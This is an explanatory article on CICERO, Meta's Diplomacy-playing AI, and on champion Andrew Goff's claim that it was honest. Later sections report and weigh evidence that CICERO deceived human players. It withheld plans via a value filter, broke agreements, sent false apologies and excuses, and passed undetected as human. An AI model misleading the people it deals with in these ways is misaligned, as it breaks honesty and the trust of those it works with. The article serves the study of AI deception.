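# Andrew Goff on CICERO, Diplomacy and whether the AI negotiator was honest

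## Andrew Goff, the game of Diplomacy and his part in CICERO

Andrew Goff is an Australian player of the board game Diplomacy and a three-time world champion. He also helped Meta build CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy against people and negotiates with them in written English. Meta announced CICERO in November 2022, and Goff is one of 26 co-authors on the paper about it in the journal *Science*. He has since argued that CICERO played better when it told the truth, and that it "lied" only by accident. Researchers outside Meta have examined its game records and called it a liar. How much weight Goff's word deserves depends on what he did on the project and how well CICERO played, and both are hard to understand without knowing the rules of Diplomacy.

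### The game

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Seven players take the powers of Europe in 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres. Each centre a player holds supports one army or fleet, so a power grows by taking centres. Russia starts with four units and everyone else with three. A player who reaches 18 centres, a majority, wins outright, though most games end earlier, in an agreed draw or at a time limit.

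Every game-year has two rounds of movement, in spring and autumn. In each round, the players first talk, usually in private and in pairs. Then they all secretly write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong. If two units try to enter the same region with equal support, neither gets in.

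Negotiation matters because one power's units can support another's. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and wants Munich, where a German army stands. The attack fails at one against one. If an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the French move, it is two against one and the German army has to leave. Germany can still save Munich with support of its own, say from a unit in Berlin, which makes it two against two. A power with three or four units can rarely push a neighbour back alone, so it needs help from another power, which will want something in return.

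Italy doesn't have to keep its word. It may have promised France the support and promised Germany the opposite ten minutes later, and France only finds out which promise was real when the orders are revealed. A "stab" is an attack on a player who had reason to think of the attacker as an ally. Messages between players are called "press". A "full-press" game allows them, while players in a "no-press" game only submit moves. Meta AI's page about the game tells newcomers that trust and cooperation are the only way to win. The rules don't require cooperation, but the way support adds up makes it close to necessary. Building this trust is hard because, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) write in their *Science* paper, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the game teaches players to trust nobody.

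### What Goff did on the project

The world title goes to the winner of the tournament at the World Diplomacy Convention, which moves from country to country. Goff won the title in Columbus in 2009, Sydney in 2011 and Washington in 2018. He also came third in 2016 and second in 2019, so he was still near the top of the game in the years just before CICERO.

The best evidence on Goff's role is the paper's statement of who did what. In it, Bakhtin and colleagues credit Goff, Karthik Konath and Markus Zijlstra with Diplomacy expertise and data annotation. They do not list Goff among the people who developed the algorithms, code and experiments, or among those who wrote the paper.

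The annotation required strong players who could judge what the program wrote. In one exercise, experts read messages it had generated for 126 game situations and marked whether each one fitted the position on the board, whether it fitted the program's planned moves, and whether it was notably better than an average human's. In another, they labelled 1,013 messages so that the team could measure how well a filter caught those that contradicted the plan. The three experts are credited jointly, so the credit doesn't show how much of the work Goff did, but he presumably supplied some of the human judgement behind the paper's figures on whether CICERO's words matched its plans.

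He also played with the program and talked about it in public. On the project's main page, *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, Meta points visitors to a clip of a game between CICERO, Goff and Meta's researchers. In short films on the gameplay page, he and two of the lead researchers, Noam Brown and Adam Lerer, discuss CICERO's play, including how it picks its allies and uses honesty as a tactic. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, for which Goff answered questions by email, describes him as a professional who worked closely with the team.

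On 8 December 2022, the CICERO team answered questions on Reddit from a shared account, MetaAI_Official, signing the answers with names or initials. Goff wrote there that he isn't an AI specialist, and that while he was "obviously OK at Diplomacy", the way his colleagues attacked problems "just blew my mind". He also mentioned seeing "under the hood" as CICERO responded to people's messages. This gave him a view of the program that its opponents never had, but it doesn't make him an authority on why the program acted as it did. He also isn't neutral, because the paper lists him under Meta AI.

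Zijlstra deserves some of the credit that might otherwise go to Goff, the more famous of the two. In the same session, Goff called him "instrumental" in organising the games, because Zijlstra knew the online Diplomacy community well, could get people to play a lot of games and took care to balance the field. Goff should therefore not be credited with staging the test or blamed for its weak points.

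### The test of 2022

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, the team entered CICERO in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league on webDiplomacy.net. These were blitz games, with about five minutes of negotiation per turn, so a game could finish within two hours. CICERO planned moves for itself and for the player it was addressing, and a language model wrote messages based on those plans. It sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game.

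The team had first aimed for games with a full day per turn. Emily Dinan, another of the lead researchers, explained on Reddit that a single such game can take months, so the team could not have collected enough of them. She added that slower games would have been harder for CICERO, since people write longer messages in them and have time to question a bot about its mistakes. Goff thought that turns of 15 to 30 minutes would be the most intense format, combining long messages with quick tactical exchanges. He also thought that in games with day-long turns, a player who answers within five minutes at any hour "would not feel right at all".

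League games stopped at the end of the game-year 1908, and the players then split the score in proportion to the squares of their centre counts, which rewards a big lead. If five players survived with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the squares would add up to 250, and the leader's 100 would earn 40% of the score. An average player gets one seventh, about 14.3%.

CICERO averaged 25.8%, and its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Meta based its headline, "more than double the average score of the human players", on these two numbers. The second follows from the first, because six opponents share the remaining 74.2%, which averages 12.4% each. It is still a large margin over 40 games.

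CICERO also ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues list every player's average score, so the ranking can be broken down. Of the 82 people, 37 played against CICERO only once. Three of the other 45 did better than CICERO, which puts it fourth out of 46. Counting everybody, nine people finished above it, six of them after a single game. One of the nine had a more convincing record, averaging 35% over eleven games. Among the 19 participants with five games or more, CICERO came second to that player.

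CICERO also won an eight-game tournament held within the league. I give this win more weight because the league result supports the same conclusion.

Participants could play up to six of the games, and only their best three counted, so those who played more had more results to draw from. Only six of the 21 participants played five or more.

Alexander Miller, who co-managed the research team, said on Reddit that the league's players ranged from newcomers to people with good results in other tournaments. A league player with the username Specialist-Regret241, who reported finishing ahead of CICERO twice and behind it once, remembered a wide range of skill and nobody from the very top of the game, but added that they had forgotten some of the people involved. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two AI researchers who had no part in the project, called the results impressive in Communications of the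 ACM but judged that CICERO was not yet at or near world-champion level. That seems fair for the 2022 league, where CICERO never faced a full table of players as strong as Goff. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes later games in which CICERO won nearly every time, including against top players.

CICERO's opponents did not know that one of the players was a bot. The site tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include bots, but nobody told these players that their game included one, and the league hid usernames during play. The team said it wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person and feared that people would treat a known bot differently. In earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to find the bot to attack it. After the test, the team told all the players about the bot and asked for consent before publishing their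 conversations.

During the 40 games, no player sent a message showing that they believed they were facing an AI. One person voiced a suspicion in the chat after a game, but it went no further. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that CICERO went undetected partly because of the time pressure and partly because people make similar mistakes. CICERO took no part in the chat after games. Goff explained that the team had considered letting a human fill in for it, but every solution "felt like we'd be faking it".

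### Goff on CICERO's temperament

Goff mostly praises CICERO's self-control. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans at a classic board game* quotes him as saying that human players soften or start to want revenge, and that CICERO never does. He called it ruthless in carrying out its strategy, but "not ruthless in a way that annoys or frustrates other players". Meta's summary of his film with Brown lists patience, focus and empathy. On Reddit he wrote that CICERO doesn't get "tilted", a poker term for letting anger spoil your decisions, and that strong human players don't either.

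Virginia Heffernan reported in WIRED in 2023 that CICERO had beaten Goff, and her article included the remark that it plays in his style. If it does, his admiration for its temperament is partly a defence of his own way of playing.

Much of this calm comes from how CICERO is built. It picks the moves it expects to score best, while leaning towards what a human would do, and holding a grudge doesn't raise its score. It also has a short memory. Dinan said on MetaAI_Official that its models typically see only the last few turns of conversation. "Never" is a little too strong, though. Brown pointed out in the same session that when all moves are worth the same, for instance when CICERO is certain to lose, it falls back on what a human would do, which may include hitting back at whoever attacked it.

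The claim that it was ruthless without annoying people is harder to check. Vice reports that an early version, which had learned from no-press games, was so merciless that, by Meta's account, people found it difficult to work with. Meta AI wrote in its announcement, *CICERO* (2022), that players often favoured working with the finished program over other humans. The league records do little to support this. One measure of cooperation is how often a player gives or receives support for another power's move and the move then happens. CICERO did this 2.6 times a game, compared with 2.1 for the orders it would have played before any talk. Talking therefore helped, but the people in the same games did it 3.5 times. The lower figure need not mean that CICERO annoyed anyone, since it may simply have needed less help.

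## Goff's claim that honesty wins, and how CICERO was built to state its plans truthfully

Goff's case for honesty rests on how Diplomacy works. A power can rarely advance alone, so players need allies, and they have to trust those allies because orders stay secret until everyone reveals them. A player who catches a lie stops trusting the liar, who may then get no help from that player's units for the rest of the game. Strong players therefore seldom lie. Goff told Vice that the best players learn that "lies are a poor strategy", and that CICERO learnt this too. Alexander Miller explained on MetaAI_Official that lying destroys the trust a player has built up.

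A player who seldom lies may still deceive often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* mentions top players who deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue. A player can leave a neighbour's false hope uncorrected, and the neighbour then has no lie to discover but may feel just as betrayed.

Goff told Vice by email that as CICERO became more truthful, it also became more likely to tell players that it was about to attack them. He reported that "it didn't matter" and that CICERO did better even when it openly announced its attacks, though one would expect the warnings to lose it centres. Goff plays this way himself and gave two reasons. The first is that a player who admits to an attack is easier to believe when they later promise not to attack. The second is that the victim can't do much with the details, because they suspect a lie about where the attack will come, then a double bluff,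 and so on until the information is useless.

These two reasons conflict. Suppose the victim can defend only one of two centres, and the attacker names the target. A victim with no idea whether to believe this has to guess, so the attack works half the time. But if the attacker has a record of telling the truth nine times in ten, the victim guards the named centre, and the attack works one time in ten. The reputation that makes a promise of peace valuable also makes a disclosed attack more likely to fail. Goff may be right that the trade is worth it, but that depends on numbers he didn't give.

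### From plan to message

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how CICERO produced its messages, and its supplement gives the settings. The earlier example of the attack on Munich can illustrate the steps. In autumn 1902, CICERO is playing France and has an army in Burgundy, and Italy could support the attack from Tyrolia.

CICERO first predicts everyone else's orders. One model, which learned from human games, proposes the orders people would be likely to give in this position after this conversation. A planning algorithm called piKL then adjusts the predictions, on the assumption that each player wants a good score but also tends to act like a human. It looks for the policy π, a probability for each possible set of orders, that maximises

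U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

Here u is the player's expected score, τ is the human-like policy, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π strays from τ, and λ sets the penalty for straying. CICERO has no separate lie detector for incoming messages. If Italy promises support, τ shifts towards support, and the planning shifts the prediction back if Italy would gain by breaking the promise. The final prediction might be a 70% chance of Italian support.

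CICERO then picks the orders with the highest total of expected score and a small bonus, λ log τ, for fitting the conversation. With λ at 0.003, an order gains about 0.7 percentage points of score over another if people would be ten times more likely to give it after the same conversation. For comparison, an average player scores 14.3%. The bonus can decide between orders with similar expected scores, but it won't make CICERO keep a promise once doing so would lower its expected score substantially. In the example, attacking Munich has the highest total.

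CICERO then turns the plan into an intent, a set of moves for itself and for the player it is addressing. Its own moves are the orders it actually plans to give, a choice that Bakhtin and colleagues say "maximizes Cicero's honesty". It chooses the other player's moves from the orders that player might plausibly give, picking the ones that would help CICERO most. It proposes that Italy give support from Tyrolia, and it might propose that Germany send the army in Berlin to Prussia instead of using it to support Munich.

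Intents also cover some later moves. Bakhtin and colleagues write of "several future turns", and the supplement puts the limit at the next round of movement, with only retreats and builds in between. In autumn 1902, the intent therefore ends with spring 1903, and CICERO has no plan that a promise about 1904 could match. The planning algorithm handles only the current turn. The later moves come from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next spring rests on a guess at what a human would do.

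A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes candidate messages based on the intent, the board and the conversation so far. Its candidates for a message to Germany might include "I'm coming for Munich", "I'm staying in Burgundy" and "Russia looks weak, have you thought about Prussia?" Several filters then remove some of the candidates. Brown and colleagues measured the filters on different sets of messages, so the rates below can't be added together.

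| Filter | What it removes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense filter (16 classifiers) | Contradictions, non-sequiturs, wrong place names, miscounts | 53% of messages in live games |
| Intent filter | Messages that make CICERO's own planned orders for this turn look less likely | 19% of messages in live games |
| Value filter | The three worst of eight candidates, if the candidates differ enough in value | Set to apply about 15% of the time |
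| Fixed rules | Repeats, very short messages, rudeness, talk of time zones or earlier games | 15% of 1,330 raw messages |

The intent filter would probably remove "I'm staying in Burgundy", because it discards a message if sending it lowers the estimated probability of the attack by more than 0.005. The value filter estimates how the recipient would respond to each candidate message. "I'm coming for Munich" is true, but Germany could respond by supporting Munich from Berlin, so it would rank near the bottom. The remark about Russia passes both filters because it contains no lie about a plan and doesn't tell Germany about the attack.

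Noam Brown acknowledged this on Reddit, writing that CICERO always inputs the action it intends to take but "might strategically withhold details" from a player it means to attack. Goff told Vice that CICERO learned "on its own" not to volunteer information, and that it usually answered specific questions honestly. The team caused some of this reticence by building the value filter to stop leaks. Brown and colleagues compare a leak to announcing "rock" in rock-paper-scissors. When experts had a preference between a message the filter kept and one it rejected, they chose the kept one 62% of the time. The team evidently thought disclosure could do harm, which is hard to reconcile with Goff's "it didn't matter".

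A separate scheduler determines whether CICERO writes to a player at all. It imitates human habits and doesn't take the intent as input. Under two rules the team added, CICERO tries to write to everyone in the first two game-years, and after that to any player it plans to cooperate with. Neither rule covers players it plans to attack later in the game.

CICERO replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the deadline it plays its latest plan. Suppose Germany replies with an offer to help France into Belgium, and the new plan is worth two percentage points more than the attack. CICERO switches, and the Italian army supports a move that CICERO doesn't make. The request to Italy was truthful when CICERO sent it. The scheduler doesn't take plans as input, so the change doesn't by itself trigger a message warning Italy.

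### The "truthful" training data

The language model had to learn which words go with which plans. The human games contained 12.9 million messages and the players' orders, but no record of what the senders intended. The team couldn't pair each message with the orders that followed, because some senders lied and others changed their minds.

They therefore trained another model to infer orders from conversations, and kept likely lies out of its training data. To find the lies, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn. They dropped the 5% of turns with the highest estimates and called the rest the "truthful" subset. The trained model then labelled every message in the human games with the orders its words implied. For each message, it saw only the conversation up to that point, plus two invented lines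 in which both players confirmed their orders. On a test set of 194 messages, the labels contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a basic version. Using the truthful subset added the last four points of that gain.

The language model still learned from liars' messages. If a human playing England promised France support and then attacked, the team labelled the message with the promised support, not the attack. The model therefore trained on promises paired with matching plans. During play, CICERO gave the model its real plan in place of the label, and the model wrote a message to match. Goff told Vice that the model had to "overcome the density of human lying" in its data. It did so largely because the team had relabelled the lies before training.

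Two expert co-authors rated messages in 126 situations they had picked as interesting, without knowing which model had written each one. With intents, 92.9% of messages were consistent with the plan and 87.3% with the state of the board. Without intents, the figures were 83.3% and 84.1%, and for a model given only the conversation they were 76.2% and 61.9%. Intents therefore cut the share of messages inconsistent with the plan from one in six to one in fourteen, before any filtering.

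The intent filter caught some of the rest. In five games played by an early version, experts found that 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) and threw out 24% of the other messages. This would leave 7 contradictory messages among about 760, just under 1%. At that rate, roughly 50 of the 5,277 messages in the league would have contradicted CICERO's plan when it sent them. The sample is small and comes from an old version, so the true number could be quite different, but it is unlikely to be zero. Jonathan Gray, another member of the team, claimed only that the filter removes "the most egregious cases".

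### Did CICERO learn that lying is a poor strategy?

CICERO learned by trial and error only in games against itself, and those games had no messages, so it didn't give up lying after doing badly at it, though Goff's "learnt" suggests it did. During play, it considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, and Bakhtin and colleagues concede that it did not model how its words might affect a relationship over a whole game. Goff's argument depends on the long-term harm of losing an ally, which CICERO had no way to weigh when it chose its words. Vice credits the AI in its headline with learning not to lie, but states in the article that CICERO's creators removed the ability to lie on purpose, which is closer to the truth.

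A more charitable reading is that the team learnt from experience that honesty wins. Goff wrote of CICERO becoming more "truthy", which suggests a series of versions, and he was in a position to see how well they did. His testimony carries some weight because he is a very strong player. But neither the paper nor its supplement compares an honest CICERO with a lying one.

The closest evidence comes from computer-only games in which one agent played six copies of another. Against six agents that imitated human players, CICERO scored 32.0%, and a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%. Against six copies of CICERO, the version without them scored 14.5%, which is about average. On the face of it, CICERO played no worse without the parts that kept it truthful.

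Brown and colleagues warn against reading the scores this way. An agent without filters sends more messages, and sending many friendly messages raises an agent's score against the imitators almost regardless of content. A setting that made CICERO send about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4%. The version without intents just wrote what a person might write in that position, so it wasn't a liar either. A proper test would need human opponents and a version that deliberately fed the language model a false plan. Emily Dinan said on MetaAI_Official that the team hadn't tried even a version without intents, or a silent one, on people, because it would probably frustrate them and they would quickly spot it as an AI.

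Even if CICERO had won more games against people with intents than without them, honesty might not have been the reason. Intents also keep the language model from proposing illegal or pointless moves, and the experts rated 37.3% of messages with intents as high quality, compared with 29.4% without. People may prefer an ally whose messages make sense. The messages may not even have mattered much. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) summarises later experiments in which restricting or removing messages did not significantly change CICERO's score.

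### When honesty pays

People seem to lie about their moves rarely. In 2020, Peskov and colleagues published a collection of twelve games in which the players had marked which of their own messages contained a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted these lies by type and found that fewer than 1.7% of all messages were lies about moves. Of 1,000 messages from the same games, 80 contained a lie of some kind. The 1.7% is low partly because many messages presumably contain no plan to lie about. Experts had marked up a concrete negotiation in 344 messages, and 59 of those (17%) were lies. The researchers selected those messages to train a model, so 17% isn't a general rate, but a player weighing a specific offer should probably expect a higher risk of a lie than 1.7%.

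Lies may also be rare because they only work at certain moments. At DeepMind, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, using agents that made formal contracts about their next moves instead of talking. Agents that always kept their contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. The researchers then added "deviators", which agreed to contracts and broke them whenever doing so looked to be to their advantage. The more sophisticated deviators won two to three times as often as the honest agents.

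Some agents punished deviators by refusing to deal with anyone who had broken a contract, which greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some line-ups reversed it. Others punished the offender by maximising their own chance of winning minus the offender's. When most players did this, deviators won less often than the punishers. The researchers then tuned a deviator to pick the best moment for betrayal against six punishers. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and broke the rest late, on average around turn 82 of 101 in one set of games, when it had much to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. It won 1.0 to 1.7% more often than the punishers.

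This supports Goff's advice to lie rarely, although the best strategy in the study still included a betrayal. Honesty worked because the other players were ready to punish betrayal. Goff admires CICERO for never acting out of revenge, but if all seven players were like that, breaking promises would be a good strategy unless they at least stopped trusting whoever had cheated them.

The punishers also responded only to moves, whatever the offender had intended. A human ally can't see intentions either, so a changed plan looks the same as a lie once the orders are revealed. If Goff is right about trust, players gain by keeping their promises. CICERO's design ensured only that a promise usually matched its plan when the promise was sent. Apart from the small bonus for fitting the conversation, little tied its later moves to what it had said earlier.

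The league made punishment harder because it hid usernames and many opponents met CICERO only once, so players could hardly carry a grudge or a good reputation into the next game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen cooperation, and DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* also mentions trust and reputation systems. Goff won his titles at a convention where many leading players presumably know one another, and honesty should help a player more there than among strangers.

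Everyone in the league also knew that the game would stop after 1908. A player who lies in the last round of movement has no later turn in which the lost trust could matter. In the earlier scoring example, the leader had 10 centres and 40% of the score, and would finish with 54% by tricking the second player out of two centres in autumn 1908. Players who foresee this also have less reason to honour a deal in spring 1908, and the doubt can spread to earlier turns. It may not spread far, because a player caught lying in 1902 still has to play six more game-years without that ally. Goff's premise about trust is therefore sound for most of a league game and weakest at the end. CICERO's estimate of a position took the game-year into account, so CICERO could favour a late stab, as any player could. By design, its messages would then either admit the attack or not mention it.

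## Did CICERO lie? Goff's answer and the disputed games

In the December 2022 Reddit session, Alexander Miller wrote that CICERO may change its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Goff agreed, writing on MetaAI_Official that CICERO only ever "lied" (his quotation marks) by accident. He wrote that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them", and that it changed its plan later.

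"By accident" is an odd description of a changed plan, though, because CICERO dropped a promise when its calculations favored other orders. The real accidents were messages that already contradicted its plan when it sent them. The team's own test suggests that these made up a little under 1% of messages, and Goff leaves them out when he says "only ever".

His answer also covers only what CICERO wrote. Goff and Noam Brown (on MetaAI_Official) both acknowledged that CICERO withheld information, and neither counted this as lying. Goff also told Vice that CICERO "usually" answered specific questions honestly, which implies that it sometimes didn't.

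### Two tests of honesty

Park, Goldstein and three colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through Meta's published game records and concluded, by contrast, that CICERO was "an expert liar". Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, told Courthouse News that a sentence in the *Science* paper had struck him as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". It said that the team had controlled CICERO's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park doubted that an honest program could have done so well, because he thought that players gain an advantage by betraying allies at pivotal moments. Goff believes nearly the opposite about the game.

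They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to reach some outcome other than the truth. A machine meets this definition if its behaviour regularly leaves people believing false things because it is optimising for something other than truth, such as winning, whether or not it has beliefs or intentions of its own. In practice, they ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

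Goff's test compares a single message with the plan behind it. Park and colleagues look at the effect on the listener and at what happens afterwards. They consider a commitment honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then keeps it. A sincere promise that CICERO later dropped passes Goff's test but fails theirs. Most people would probably agree with Goff that such a promise wasn't a lie, and would call the person who dropped it unreliable. But someone who dropped promises whenever it was useful would soon get a reputation for dishonesty.

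A shortened quotation adds to the disagreement. Park and colleagues set out to disprove the claim that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. The phrase comes from a tweet by Mike Lewis of the CICERO team. Their reference list includes the rest of the tweet, where Lewis adds that all of CICERO's messages "correspond to actions it currently plans to take". CICERO did intentionally attack its allies, so the first half of the tweet is wrong as most players would understand it. The second half is the same claim Goff makes, and an attack on an ally doesn't refute it.

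### What the intents could keep honest

According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, most messages in Diplomacy are about past, current and future turns, alliances, or third parties, and a few have nothing to do with the game. CICERO's intents contained only planned moves, so they could help keep a promise such as "I'll support you into Belgium" honest. They couldn't do the same for claims about last turn, what Turkey had said or CICERO itself, because planned moves don't make such claims true or false.

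| What CICERO does | At the moment of sending | Can a check against the intent catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about a plan | The message contradicts the orders CICERO plans to give | Yes, though the filter missed about a third in the team's test |
| Changes its plan | The message matches the plan, which changes later | No, the message is still true |
| Withholds | CICERO leaves the plan out or sends nothing | No, there is no false statement to find |
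| Makes a false excuse | The message misdescribes the past or CICERO itself | No, the claim isn't about a planned move |

Goff's defence covers changed plans, and the disputed cases include all four.

### France, England and the North Sea

The most serious charge comes from a game in which CICERO played France. In the 2023 account, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this "premeditated deception". They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because CICERO planned the betrayal with Germany before it allied with England.

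The order of the messages doesn't prove this. CICERO replanned whenever it sent or received a message, so it could have planned the attack while writing to Germany, switched to defending England while talking to England, and switched back when it returned to Germany. Each message would then have matched its plan at the time. The design allows this, though two changes of plan in quick succession are less likely than one. Alternatively, CICERO may have planned the attack all along and a lie got past the filter. We would need to know CICERO's plan when it wrote to England to tell which happened, but Park and colleagues argue from what it wrote and did.

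Intents were also poorly suited to this kind of promise, because an intent is a list of moves and a promise to defend England if someone invades is conditional. CICERO may have had no planned move that matched or contradicted it. In that case, the message wasn't a lie about a plan, but Goff couldn't say that CICERO "meant" it either.

In May 2024, the journal *Patterns* published a revised version, *AI deception* by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), which describes a different promise. After agreeing with Germany on a "Sealion", an alliance against England, CICERO told England that it would support a move from the North Sea to Belgium. At the end of the turn, it attacked England in Belgium instead. This is better evidence than the 2023 account because it compares a specific promise with the order CICERO gave in the same turn. Intents were designed for this kind of promise. Park and colleagues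 again rule out a change of mind, and mention two more cases of premeditated deception in their supplement.

CICERO could have changed its mind here too. It could also have planned to support the English fleet into Belgium while hoping that Germany would take the sea the fleet had left. The offer to England would then have been true but also part of a trap, because England didn't know about the deal with Germany. It would pass Goff's test, but it would be deception under Park's definition if CICERO did this regularly.

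The attack on Belgium is harder to explain as part of such a trap. If a French unit kept the English fleet out of Belgium, the fleet stayed in the North Sea, where Germany wanted to go. That would be a strange last step in a plot to lure the fleet away, and a late change of plan explains the attack at least as well. The attack doesn't rule out a lie from the start, since the orders would look the same either way.

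"Premeditated" also suggests more foresight than CICERO had. The preprint describes it as "planning in advance to build a fake alliance", but CICERO planned moves and had no component for planning a series of conversations. The closest it had was the value filter, which worked on one message at a time and could favour a message that led England to leave itself open. That meets Park's definition, which doesn't require advance planning.

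It is also unclear who started the plot. In their article for The Conversation, *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, Park and colleagues write that CICERO "reached out to Germany" with a plan to trick England. In their paper, they describe the case twice and say only that CICERO conspired with Germany, which would also be true if the human playing Germany had suggested the plan.

### Two broken agreements

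In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues class this as betrayal but don't claim that CICERO was insincere when it made the agreement, so Goff's explanation could well be right. But players usually expect a demilitarised zone to last for some time, and CICERO's intents ended with the next round of movement, so they covered at most the first turn or two of the promise.

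England also kept relying on the agreement after CICERO had abandoned it. Nothing in the design prompted CICERO to correct this, and the value filter made a warning less likely. If a person makes a sincere promise, changes their mind and deliberately lets the other side keep counting on it, most people would say the deception starts when they stay silent. Goff's test misses this because it covers only the moment a message is sent. Park's second condition, that the speaker keep the commitment, catches it, but a player who changes their mind and gives fair warning would also fail that condition.

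The other broken agreement was a non-aggression agreement between CICERO, playing Austria, and the human player of Russia. CICERO attacked Russia, and when the player asked why, it replied that "to be honest" it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, had pointed out the exchange on Twitter, and Park and colleagues present the reply as CICERO's explanation of its deception.

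The attack is consistent with a change of plan, since nothing in the exchange shows that CICERO intended it when it made the agreement. The reply is little evidence of CICERO's motive. CICERO did predict other players' orders, so it may really have expected Russia to attack. But the language model's input didn't include why CICERO had dropped an earlier plan. The model produced the sort of explanation a person would give, and if it was true, that was partly luck.

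### Silence, and talk with other players

CICERO could also harm an ally without telling them anything false. Adam Lerer told a story about an Austrian ally whom CICERO undermined through its talks with other players. CICERO would pass Goff's test here if what it told each player about its own moves matched its plan. Park and colleagues would consider whether Austria kept trusting the alliance and whether CICERO regularly treated allies this way.

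Markus Zijlstra, Goff's fellow Diplomacy expert on the project, has since described CICERO's silences in more detail. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., August 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, quotes him at length. Zijlstra agrees with Goff that CICERO "generally would not lie about what it was doing". But once it had decided to stab a player, or do something else the player would resent, it stopped writing to them. It generated honest messages, but a filter rejected them all because sending them would have put it at a disadvantage. CICERO also sometimes went quiet when an ally turned down its plan and proposed one that suited it less.

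His explanation doesn't quite match the published settings, under which the value filter dropped only three of eight candidate messages. The other filters may have removed the rest, or the scheduler may have sent nothing. Either way, the player received no message and had no false statement to object to later.

Some researchers treat this concealment as the main form of deception in CICERO. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes CICERO as deceptive because of what it leads its targets to accept, regardless of what its designers intended, and cites the value filter as a way of concealing hostile plans. It also claims that deception was not "an anticipated outcome" of the project. That claim is hard to accept when it comes to withholding plans, since the team built the filter to do this.

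### False excuses

CICERO's servers once went down for ten minutes during a game. When CICERO came back, a human player asked where it had been, and it answered, "I am on the phone with my gf". Emily Dinan posted the exchange on Twitter as a joke at CICERO's expense. Park and colleagues call the answer a "bald-faced lie" and suggest it may have helped CICERO by making it seem human.

Goff's explanation doesn't work here, because the statement was false from the start and no plan had changed. Whether it was a lie depends on the definition. In their appendix, Park and colleagues give the traditional one, that a liar says something they believe to be false and intends the listener to believe it. CICERO's language model had no information about the outage and wrote what a person might write, so it probably had no belief on the subject. Park and colleagues also cite the philosopher Roy Sorensen,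 who defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". By that standard the claim about a girlfriend was a lie, but if CICERO had no beliefs at all, so was every other statement it made, including the true ones. Calling the claim a "false excuse" avoids having to decide what CICERO believed.

Zijlstra describes a more regular pattern, which is stronger evidence than one joke about a girlfriend. After one of its silences, particularly when it was trying to keep working with the player, CICERO would "quite often" open the next round of talks by apologising. It wrote that it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra says that this worked surprisingly well as long as CICERO didn't repeat it with the same player. The player often forgave the move as a mistake and kept cooperating, which left CICERO much better off.

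The apology was false. If an ally had proposed a different plan, CICERO had already taken it into account and chosen other orders. The intent filter would not have blocked the apology, because it was about last turn's orders. Dharna and colleagues write that CICERO "learned to exploit" the communication phase, but its trial-and-error training contained no messages. Zijlstra more plausibly guesses that CICERO picked up the apology from the human games, since people often say this after a silence.

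Zijlstra's account is the strongest evidence against Goff's "only ever". He otherwise agrees with Goff about CICERO's honesty, yet he describes repeated false statements that a change of plan can't excuse. These fit Park's definition better than the girlfriend claim does, because the false belief was about the game and helped CICERO keep a useful ally. But Zijlstra was recalling games from years earlier, and he gives no count.

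### Revisions and replies

The *Patterns* version of the paper is a little more cautious. It changes "bald-faced lies" to "outright falsehoods" in its general charge against CICERO, and Park and colleagues now concede that the word "systematic" in their definition is subjective. They use the definition "more as a guide than a consistently applicable standard". They still conclude that CICERO showed a clear pattern of failing to keep its commitments.

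A handful of examples can't establish how common this was among the league's 5,277 messages. They are enough to disprove "never", but the *Science* paper had claimed only that CICERO was "largely" honest. A largely honest program could still produce every case described here. Park and colleagues went further in a summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, where they called the creators' claims to have trained CICERO to act honestly "false". But the team did train it that way, and Park and colleagues acknowledge the team's "significant efforts" in their own paper, so the dispute is about how well the training worked.

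Meta did not contest the claim about CICERO's deceptions when the *Patterns* version came out, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2024). The company called CICERO "purely a research project", with models trained solely to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in its products. This response addresses the worry that CICERO's behavior might spread to other software, but not whether CICERO lied. Goff had made his statement the year before the preprint appeared, and he has no known later reply to Park and colleagues.

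## How well CICERO and later language models negotiate

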